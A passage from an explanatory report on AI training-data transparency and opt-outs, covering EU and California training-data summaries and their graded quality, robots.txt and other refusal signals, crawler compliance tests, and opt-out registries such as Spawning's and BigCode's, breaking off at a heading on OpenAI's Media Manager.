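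A developer that qualifies for the exemption must still publish a notice. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* describes it as a detailed document in plain language. According to Sidley, the notice may have to list the sources "to the greatest extent possible", state whether they are open to the public, and describe the crawler. Good practice may also include a searchable list of the domain names and pages scraped, the dates of collection and, for a purchased dataset, contact details for whoever first collected it. The searchable list would help people most. The designer from the earlier example could enter the slide-sharing site's address and see whether the developer had copied the page with the résumé. Someone who does not know which page they appear on would need a tool that searches by name or face.

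### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used to train each model (Article 53(1)(d)). They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends this requirement to all stages of training and to open-source models. Companies fill in the size and type of the data, its sources, and how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Sources include public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated data.

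For scraped websites, the company must cover the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains. The notice is ambiguous about whether the company must list these domains or only summarise them. According to a footnote, it should provide "a list of the internet domain names", but according to the main text, it should summarise that list in "summarised narrative form". If a company crawled as many domains as one Common Crawl release, the top 10% would be more than three million names, so people would need a way to search a full list. For a site outside the list, the European Commission recommends that companies tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped it, but this is voluntary.

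The Commission expects the summaries to help data subjects as well as copyright holders use their rights. It also states that the summaries do not replace the information people are entitled to under data protection law, and that the AI Office will not check whether a model used any specific item. The template requires only minimal information about user data. It also requires little about licensed archives, because the copyright owners already know about their own deals. But the people who appear in a licensed photograph are not party to the deal and may not know about it.

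California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected it and whether it includes personal information. The law has no common template, and developers can interpret the required level of detail very differently.

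### What a named person can learn

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those are the highest size categories in the template, so the real figures could be far higher. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the section for the most relevant domain names, it lists types of site instead, including "document-hosting and sharing services", "community and general-interest sites" and government resources.

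The designer would learn from this that OpenAI crawled the kind of site that hosted the résumé. The summary does not name the site, so the designer cannot tell whether OpenAI crawled it. The summary also does not list which Common Crawl releases OpenAI used, so looking up the page in Common Crawl's index would not settle the question. The passer-by at the festival would learn that the images include people, but neither person could find out whether their own data was in the training set.

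OpenAI's answers about its training data could easily mislead a ChatGPT user. OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that model, and "yes" to the next question, about its other services and products. It then lists ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as products whose conversations it may use, subject to users' settings. The "no" probably means that nobody had chatted with GPT-6 Astra before its release, so any conversations it used came from earlier models. A user who stopped reading at "no" would think their chats had not been used. Further on, OpenAI says that it "may use" them and links to the controls, but it does not say whether it did.

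OpenAI's California disclosure covers all its systems in a few paragraphs and doesn't name any datasets. It acknowledges that some of the data may include personal information, and points to a portal where people can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is different from removing it from the training data. The disclosure says OpenAI began collecting data around 2018, but the EU summary gives a crawling period that begins in March 2013, before the company existed. Neither document explains the earlier date, which may come from older web archives. Someone who deleted a page in 2016 might see no cause for concern in the California disclosure.

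Developers can disclose much more than this. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), a public research effort, describes 17 trillion tokens of public text in the summary for version 1.5 of its Apertus model. It says it filtered the data for personal information where applicable and for refusals in robots.txt files. Since Apertus is an open-data model, others can obtain the datasets behind it. In its evaluation of an Apertus summary, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, names them individually, including FineWeb-2 for web pages and The Stack for code. People with the right skills could download these datasets and search for their own names, or someone could do it for them. That takes far more effort than reading a notice, but it can show whether a particular person appears in the data.

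### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the EU summaries. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the company gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each applicable check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and important questions carry more weight. The scores produce two grades, one for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and one for usefulness (how easy it is to access and understand). One researcher scored each summary and then reviewed the scores with a second, so the grades do not come from two independent readings.

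In January 2026 the team found only four published summaries and one similar document, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Apertus got the highest grades, an A and an A+, and Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got the lowest, a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

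Many more summaries have appeared since then. The project's running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 by December 2026. These are some of the grades.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus v1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
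| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades measure how well a company filled in the template, so a good grade does not mean that people can find out whether they appear in the training data. Bria AI, which makes image models, reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Blankvoort and colleagues gave its summary an A for usefulness, but a person pictured in one of the licensed photographs could not learn that from the summary.

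The low grades are more informative because they reflect missing answers to questions that are in the template. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most companies that used Common Crawl did not state which version. Some companies, such as Mistral, did not name their crawler, so website owners could not tell which program to block. The summaries were also hard to find, and the researchers found several only after a long manual search.

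OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra describe private datasets and crawling in nearly the same words. The AI Accountability Lab marked the missing domain names in the GPT-5.5 summary as a serious fault, and the GPT-6 Astra summary still does not give them.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance. In August the lab had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 were missing, and by December it had found 80 and believed that 46 were missing. About a third were missing both times, which suggests that enforcement has not yet reduced this share. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some models on the list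 may be covered by a related model's summary.

Some companies can lawfully go without a summary for now. Kieran Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, notes that companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. A company may therefore have a summary only because it released a model recently. Maynard also notes that every company ticks the box for "publicly available datasets", so readers learn almost nothing from that answer.

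For now, the most useful detail in OpenAI's summary may be the name of its crawler, GPTBot, because website owners can use the name to tell the crawler not to visit their sites.

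## Refusing through a website: robots.txt and related signals

To keep GPTBot away, a website owner adds a rule to robots.txt, a plain text file that crawlers can find at a fixed address on every site that has one. Owners have used these files since the mid-1990s, at first mainly to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. A photographer's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

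User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The first line names a crawler, and the second bars it from every address that starts with a slash, which is the whole site. The asterisk begins a group of rules for all crawlers the file does not name. These crawlers may visit everything except the /clients/ folder. The last line is a Content Signal, a format the web infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. It permits use of the pages for search but not for AI training.

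A Disallow line controls who may fetch a page, while a Content Signal covers how they may use it afterwards. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues argued for signals about use because a site owner relying on Disallow lines alone has to know every crawler's name and purpose.

The names are easy to get wrong. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, builds its search index with OAI-SearchBot, and fetches pages for ChatGPT users with ChatGPT-User, so barring one does not bar the other two. Google and Apple each use one crawler for several purposes. An owner who wants to stay in their search results but out of training has to write rules for Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, which are labels the two companies look for in the file, not separate crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic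 did not recognise, without barring its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

The photographer's file also leaves a gap because it allows CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. OpenAI lists Common Crawl among its sources, so it could obtain the pages without GPTBot visiting the site. The Content Signal covers this case in principle, but only if developers check the signal for each archived page before training on it.

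### Other formats and the search for a standard

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is a format specifically for refusing text and data mining, the legal term for automated analysis of large amounts of material. An owner can put the refusal in a file on the site, in the header the server sends with each page, or in a tag inside the page. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium published the final version in May 2024, but it is not on the consortium's standards track. Hardly anyone uses it: Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million European websites and found refusal files on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

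The art site DeviantArt proposed a simpler "noai" tag for web pages. In October 2024, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found the tag on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification of robots.txt in 2022 and set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group's drafts cover a shared vocabulary for uses such as AI training, and a way to attach a preference to a page through robots.txt or the server's header. Lawenda wrote in November 2026 that no agreed standard defines what counts as an appropriate opt-out. The European Commission opened a consultation on the available protocols in December 2025, but by October 2026 it had not published a list of the ones developers should recognise.

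A standard would define what a signal means, but not the consequences for a developer that ignores it. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a file for consent and payment, argues that robots.txt only states a preference and cannot function as a licensing system.

### Legal weight in the EU

In the EU, a refusal in robots.txt can change what a developer may lawfully copy. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works online. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to identify and comply with these reservations. A developer that copies a work despite a valid reservation needs permission or another exception, such as the one in Article 3, which covers scientific research by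 research organisations and has no opt-out.

Countries and courts differ on which signals are valid. Lawenda explains that German law accepts a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law requires no particular form. An appeal court in Budapest treated robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about search indexing. A court in Amsterdam, however, found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. On that reasoning, the first two lines of the photographer's file might not reserve any rights against developers other than OpenAI.

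Whether Article 4 covers the training of language models at all is also unsettled. If it does not, developers in the EU would generally need permission to train on protected works, and rightholders would not need to opt out. A Hungarian court put the question to the EU's Court of Justice in a publisher's case against Google. In November 2026, an advocate general, whose advice the court need not follow, recommended that it decline to answer. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that he saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses the exception anyway, but the court will leave the question for a later case if it follows his advice.

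A German ruling may come sooner, in a photographer's lawsuit against LAION, the nonprofit behind the LAION-5B dataset, for copying a picture. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September (Deutschlandfunk, *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training*, 2026) and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). One issue is whether a ban written in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a site's terms, counts as machine-readable. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that it may, and the appeal court called the question disputed in 2025. The appeal court also treated a reservation made by the photographer's image agency as the photographer's own, which could matter for the many refusals set by someone other than the rightholder.

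All of this is copyright law, so it does not help the passer-by in the festival photograph.

### How refusals spread

Many websites began refusing AI crawlers in the second half of 2023, after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Longpre and colleagues traced the change through C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text collections built from Common Crawl. For 14,000 of the web domains behind these collections, they retrieved archived copies of robots.txt files dating from January 2016 to April 2024. They called text restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler belonging to a listed AI company or web archive.

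By this measure, the restricted share of text in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. These figures overstate the restrictions on any one developer, because a site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted. The largest sites in C4 barred OpenAI from 25.9% of their text, but Meta from only 4.1%.

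Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 popular sites until October 2024 and found that the share refusing AI crawlers was levelling off, whereas Longpre and colleagues had forecast a further rise. By then, 12% to 14% of the most popular sites and 8% to 10% of the others completely barred at least one AI crawler. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI.

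Popular sites restrict crawlers much more often than other sites do. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt files on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains in their collections but on only 3.4% of a random sample. Many sites have no rules specifically for AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files they collected had only general rules for all crawlers.

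### Who sets the refusal

Lawenda studied ordinary websites to find out who wrote each refusal. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from Common Crawl, and 3,445,751 of them responded. For each of these, the study collected robots.txt, the home page's headers and tags, and any TDMRep or similar file. A site counted as refusing if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, carried a signal such as ai-train=no, or stated a refusal in words in one of these files. A rule barring every crawler did not count, since it does not mention AI.

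Only 1.3% of sites (45,837) refused, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Of the sites that barred AI crawlers by name, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. Between 18% and 53% barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so in most countries AI developers could still get pages from most of these sites through Common Crawl.

To find out who had written the refusals, Lawenda compared the files with the templates of companies that build or host websites. Templates that refuse by default produced 78% of the refusals on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% on the other three. Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Without its template, the refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% on the Czech list and from 2.94% to 0.88% on the Slovak list.

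| Vendor | Refusal | Starting position | Share of the vendor's sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | Bars AI crawlers | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | ai-train=no | On | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare | robots.txt that Cloudflare manages | Off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Bars AI crawlers | Off | 0.19% |

The gap is very large, although the comparison is not an experiment and Polish shopkeepers may feel differently about AI than Squarespace's customers do. The timing at Shoptet also suggests that the default is the cause. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. It is hard to believe that 23 shopkeepers made the same decision within a few weeks.

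Even the files that matched no template were often not the site owner's work. Lawenda classed 42% to 58% of refusals in Poland, Hungary and Germany as individual files, but 43% of those files looked machine-generated. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, such as blank lines and the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of all sites still had individual refusals.

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". Site owners on Shoptet who have never opened the settings have not decided to refuse AI training, any more than chatbot users who leave their settings untouched have decided to agree to it. Wrongly assuming refusal does less harm than wrongly assuming agreement. Shoptet's default still allows search engines, so an owner who would have welcomed AI training loses little and can switch the refusal off. If a platform sets no refusal, an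 owner who would have refused cannot get the pages back out of a trained model. A default refusal is therefore easier to defend than default training, although neither shows what the owner wants.

A survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that many website owners who leave crawler blocking off would like to refuse. Of the 203 artists surveyed, over 97% wanted a way to keep crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Among the 38 who knew of it and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. The sample probably leans towards artists who were worried about AI, because the team recruited through artists' own networks and many respondents already used software to protect their pictures from it.

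The team then checked 1,182 artists' websites listed by two US artists' associations. Most of the hosting companies did not let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offered a single switch to refuse AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on, compared with 0.19% of Squarespace sites in Lawenda's five countries. Most of the Squarespace artists had therefore not refused, even though the switch was easy to use and their profession has strong feelings about AI.

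### Why lists built from Common Crawl miss refusals

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely appears in its archive or in any list of websites taken from the archive. Researchers who use such a list to count refusals therefore miss many of the sites that refuse.

Lawenda measured the loss in Slovakia, where the domain registry publishes every registered name. In a random sample of 10,000 domains, 7,787 responded, and 4.30% of those refused AI training. The rate was 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the refusals. Sites that bar CCBot account for the difference. They made up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it.

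The random registry sample also weakens the study's most striking result. Default settings produced 71% of the refusals on the Slovak list but only 30% of those in the random sample. The list is full of Shoptet shops, whose signal does not block CCBot, and it omits nearly all the owners who turned on Cloudflare's file, which does block it. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but no other registry in the study publishes the names needed to check.

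### Conflicting signals on images

Owners can also signal refusal in an image file itself, for example with a watermark or a copyright notice in the metadata. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for these signals in CommonPool, which Hong and colleagues had audited for personal data. They searched samples restricted to English captions and extrapolated from the results.

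About 122 million of the English-language items had a copyright notice in the caption, the metadata or the picture itself. Searches of these three places found mostly different images, so a developer who checked only captions would miss most of the notices. The team also checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106. Even the best of the four detection programs they tried either missed more than a quarter of these watermarks or raised too many false alarms to be used for filtering billions of pictures.

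The 50 domains that supplied the most images accounted for about 45% of the sample, and 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms of service prohibited scraping. Not all copyright notices and terms of service refuse AI training. A copyright notice identifies a picture's owner and does not mention training, and only 3.2% of the images came from sites whose terms prohibited both scraping and AI use outright. The figures therefore include owners who had limited copying without considering AI.

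A site's signals can also conflict over time. CommonPool came from Common Crawl, so CCBot must have been allowed onto the original pages. By 2025, however, nearly 314,000 images in Lee and colleagues' sample were from sites that barred CCBot completely. The team suspects that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl archived their pages. The rule has little effect on people who download CommonPool today, because the script that fetches the images does not identify itself as CCBot or GPTBot.

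CommonPool also leaves out the address of the page on which each picture appeared, and the image's own address often belongs to a storage company such as Amazon. A developer who wanted to respect the photographer's terms would find Amazon's terms instead. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators publish the page address as well. Downloaders are supposed to check ai.txt, a format from the company Spawning, when they fetch a picture. An owner could therefore still refuse after the picture had entered a list, but only if the person running the script chooses to check.

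### Whether crawlers obey

Operators decide whether their crawlers follow robots.txt, and two research teams have tested what crawlers do. Liu and colleagues built two small websites, one whose robots.txt file barred all crawlers with an asterisk and another whose file barred AI crawlers by name. They logged every visit for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and one of Meta's crawlers. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file.

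The team also asked AI assistants to open the pages. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt. Outside companies run the crawlers for apps in ChatGPT's store, and of 23 the team tested, only one reliably read and obeyed the file. These crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question rather than to train a model. But the page's text becomes part of the chat, and a company that trains on chats may train on it.

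*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on a busy university website. The researchers put up four versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. The first had almost no restrictions, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed them into only one folder, and the last barred them from the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, kept their access throughout. For every other crawler, the researchers calculated the share of its requests that followed the rules. Under the last version, a crawler scored 100% only if it requested nothing except robots.txt.

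| Crawler | Operator and main use | One folder allowed | Whole site barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 30.5% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | 0% | 2.8% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, assistant | 13.1% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple, AI search | 44.4% | 4.3% |

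Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less often than mild ones. Averaged across all types of crawler, compliance scores fell from 62% for the waiting time to 26% for the full ban. Crawlers that collect AI training data did not follow this pattern. They scored 56% for the waiting time, 35% for the single folder and 77% for the full ban, which is the relevant rule for an owner who wants to refuse training altogether.

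Some crawlers may have scored low because they were slow to recheck robots.txt, not because they ignored it. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file within a week, so a crawler could spend half of a two-week test following the previous version. This might explain why GPTBot scored badly with the single folder but perfectly two weeks later, when most of the site had already been off limits for a while.

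The two studies disagree about Applebot, which obeyed Liu and colleagues' rules but seemed to ignore Kim and colleagues' ban. The wording of the ban is a likely reason. Apple says that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the university's file let Googlebot in. Apple could therefore reasonably conclude that its crawler was allowed, even though the university thought it had barred it.

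Impostor crawlers are a smaller problem. Any program can call itself GPTBot, so Kim and colleagues checked which networks the requests came from. They found requests that appeared to impersonate 18 well-known crawlers, but usually fewer than five per crawler. The university's filters had probably blocked others before they were logged.

Together, the tests give a site's owner good reason to expect OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers to respect a full ban, but no reason to expect ByteDance's to do so. The tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the most recent compliance study that Lawenda cites, from July 2026, concerns AI assistants. Neither test could track what happened to a page after a crawler collected it. Liu and colleagues point out that if a company says it does not train on pages from its search crawler, the site's owner cannot verify this.

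Website owners who don't trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can set their server to block them. Liu and colleagues estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers by name in this way in October 2024, and hardly any of those sites also named them in robots.txt. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers this way. Blocking stops a crawler that would ignore robots.txt, if it uses its real name or the server recognises it by other means. But when a company uses one crawler for both training and search, an owner can't block one use without blocking the other, and a site that blocks Googlebot will disappear from Google's search results.

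### What a person cannot do through a website

A website's operator controls its robots.txt file. A graphic designer who posted a résumé on a slide-sharing service can only ask the company to change the file or take the résumé down. A passer-by in a newspaper's festival photograph depends on the newspaper. If the newspaper bars AI crawlers to protect its articles, crawlers that obey the rule will also skip the photograph. If it then sells a licence to OpenAI and removes the rule, as many publishers have, the passer-by loses that protection and will probably never hear about it.

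A new robots.txt rule also doesn't remove copies that were already collected. C4 contains pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019, four years before sites could block GPTBot by name. A site that blocks CCBot today can stay out of future Common Crawl releases, but any of its pages already in C4 remain there and in the copies developers have downloaded.

A site's robots.txt also does not cover copies on other sites. When someone pins the résumé to a collection on another site, that site's robots.txt applies, and it may allow every crawler. The designer would have to find each copy and persuade each host to block crawlers. A watermark or metadata can stay with the picture, but developers would have to look for it, and current software often misses watermarks. To refuse once for every copy, the designer would need a signal tied to the résumé itself, or to the designer's name, that developers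 check before training.

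## Opt-out registries for people and works

An opt-out registry is a shared list of refusals that developers can check before they train a model. A person or rightholder enters an identifier for a work or person, such as a name or a code computed from a picture, and states which uses they allow. A developer then searches its own data for that identifier and leaves out whatever matches. Because the list is central, a refusal can cover copies on websites whose owners have never blocked a crawler.

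Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how a registry of works can operate. The owner's software computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the file and creates a record containing the fingerprint and the owner's refusal. When the developer's software obtains a file, it computes the fingerprint in the same way and looks it up in the registry. Owners can later change their choice by editing the record, which they cannot do with a notice inside a file that other people have already copied.

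Developers may download the pictures in a dataset such as LAION-5B months or years after a curator listed them, and people may register refusals in the meantime. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* therefore argues for checking for refusals at the time of training.

### Choosing an identifier

A registry can use several kinds of identifier, and each one catches different material.

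| Identifier | What it catches | What it misses | What it reveals about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | The copy at that address | Copies elsewhere | Which pages they want left out |
| File fingerprint | Copies of the same file, including some altered ones | Other pictures of the same person, or text quoted elsewhere | Little, if they compute it on their own device |
| Account name | Everything under that account on one service | Their work or image under someone else's account | That the account is theirs, if the registry checks |
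| Personal name | Text that names them, and text about their namesakes | Nicknames, misspellings and uncaptioned photographs | Their identity and their wish to be left out |
| Face | Pictures of them from any source | Text, and faces too small or hidden to recognise | A face scan, which they cannot change if it leaks |

Wolters Kluwer describes software that computes a file's fingerprint inside a web browser, so the graphic designer could register the résumé's fingerprint without uploading the résumé. That fingerprint would cover the copy that someone pinned to another site. The passer-by at the festival would need a copy of the newspaper's photograph to compute its fingerprint, and a photograph taken a moment later would have a different fingerprint.

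The leading fingerprint is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. It combines a code for the exact bytes of a file with others that stay similar when the file changes slightly. Wolters Kluwer and Bitkom, a German trade association for digital companies, disagree about its reliability, and neither gives an error rate. Wolters Kluwer describes it as robust to compression, cropping and minor edits. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) calls the method outdated and prone to collisions, in which different works get matching codes, and warns of huge numbers of errors at web scale.

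False matches may matter less than Bitkom suggests. If one image in a million wrongly matched an entry, a developer filtering CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would lose about 12,800, which would hardly affect a model. Missed copies are more serious for the person who refused, because a single missed copy of the résumé leaves the designer's phone number in the data.

A face registry could help find a passer-by in pictures they have never seen. But to check it, a developer would have to scan every face in its data, including those of people who never registered. Software must also detect faces before it can compare them. Hong and colleagues report that in the CommonPool curators' own tests, their detector found 90.5% of faces, and about a quarter of its detections were not faces. Any errors in recognising people would add to these.

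Search tools that help people find themselves in training data can also help strangers find them. Hong and colleagues raise this concern about a text search tool for LAION-5B, whose public website has since gone offline. A stalker could upload someone else's photograph to a face search tool. The operator could require a live selfie first, but would then collect even more sensitive data from the people the tool is meant to protect.

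### The matching problem: an illustration

Suppose 2,000 people share the designer's name, and a training set contains 40 documents about each of them, with no overlap. The designer asks the developer to leave out every document about the designer. The developer could filter on the name alone, or also require the designer's town and employer to match.

| | Name only | Name, town and employer |
|---|---|---|
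| Documents removed | 80,000 | 40 |
| About the designer | 40 | 30 |
| About other people | 79,960 | 10 |
| Designer's documents missed | 0 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.05% | 75% |
| Recall | 100% | 75% |

Precision is the share of removed documents that are about the designer. Recall is the share of documents about the designer that the filter removes. The narrower filter has far better precision, but it misses documents that leave out the town or employer, such as a list of race results or a page from before the designer took the job. It also requires the designer to give the registry more personal information.

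A developer could accept the name-only filter for one person, because it would remove only 80,000 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents, or less than one in 100,000. But if 10,000 people with different, equally common names made the same request, the filter would remove 800 million documents, or about 8% of the collection. The narrower filter would remove 400,000, of which 100,000 would be about someone else.

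An opt-out can also affect other people who share the registered name. Some may want their writing in the data, and if one of them is a senator, the model will learn less about the senator's record. A developer could delete a document only when all the details in the registry entry match, and mask the name when only the name matches. Masking keeps the rest of the text, but it would still hide the senator's name.

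### Registries for pictures, faces and voices

Spawning's best-known tool is Have I Been Trained, a website for searching image datasets. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that people need such a tool to see the pictures behind a dataset's links. Artists can then add works to the company's Do Not Train registry. According to Hong and colleagues, Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, connected its site to Spawning's tools so that people could search the dataset and ask for removal.

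Bitkom reports that Spawning's registry has had outages, that checking each item slows developers down, and that the registry does not reliably verify who owns a work. Bitkom's members include companies that might have to do the checking, so they have a reason to find fault. The unreliable verification is a weakness, but a false entry does limited harm because it keeps a picture out of training without giving the impostor any right to sell or use it.

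The registry's current reach is unclear. The latest development listed in datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* is the September 2025 launch of Face Reveal, an addition to Have I Been Trained. Bitkom said in January 2026 that companies made very limited use of this registry and the other opt-out tools it reviewed. Spawning's related ai.txt file has also spread very little. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a count by a news industry standards body, lists it on 4 of 502 publishers' sites.

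A newer registry, the Human Consent Registry, covers people directly. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened it in June 2026. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) describes three settings for a person's name, image, voice, likeness and movement: allow AI use, allow it on certain terms, or prohibit it. Agents and guilds can also register people. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) quotes the underlying standard as applying to an identity "wherever it appears", so a person does not have to list web addresses.

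Such a registry would suit passers-by, who do not know which pages to list. But AI companies are not required to check it, and Gizmodo warns that people who register give a lot of personal data to a third party. Actors may find registering worthwhile because a recognisable voice has commercial value, while passers-by give up similar information for a much less certain benefit.

### BigCode's lookup and removal process

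BigCode, an open research project on AI for programming, built The Stack, a collection of public source code. Its lookup tool, "Am I in The Stack?", takes a username from the code-hosting site GitHub and lists that user's repositories (project folders) in the dataset. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, a programmer can request removal by posting on GitHub. BigCode checks that the account owns the code, leaves the code out of the next version, and stores the request so that the code does not return later.

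Account names work well here because most of the data comes from one service where people already log in. A programmer can prove ownership by posting from the account, without sending a passport. The tool can also reveal copies that a programmer thought were gone. BigCode notes that version 2.0 came from the Software Heritage archive, so it may include repositories no longer on GitHub.

Version 1.1 of The Stack, BigCode's dataset of source code, excluded code covered by opt-out requests that arrived by 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 did the same for requests that arrived by 9 February 2023. The Turing Way, an online handbook for data researchers, reports that only 44 people had opted out when BigCode processed the data for StarCoder, its code-writing model. By May 2023, people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. BigCode's terms require downloaders to switch to the latest permitted version,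 but programmers who opt out cannot see whether they do.

One programmer's complaint suggests that even BigCode struggled to keep its dataset versions in sync. In *Legal issue(s)*, a report on the dataset's page, arborelia wrote that the lookup tool showed their code as removed from version 2.1, while Hugging Face still distributed version 2.0.1. They also objected that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the older version, and that version 2.0 ignored requests from the previous year, which by their account were most of the requests. BigCode may have trained the model before version 2.1 was ready, but either way, arborelia's successful removal request did not keep their code out of the model.

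Registries that identify people by account name also leave out those who contribute to shared projects. In a forum thread for the NixOS operating system, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor explained that they could not remove their work because it belonged to the organisation's account. They had to ask someone with enough authority to apply for the whole project. BigCode does let people list their individual commits (recorded changes to code) in opt-out requests, but removing one person's lines from a shared file may leave code that no longer makes sense.

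### OpenAI's Media Manager

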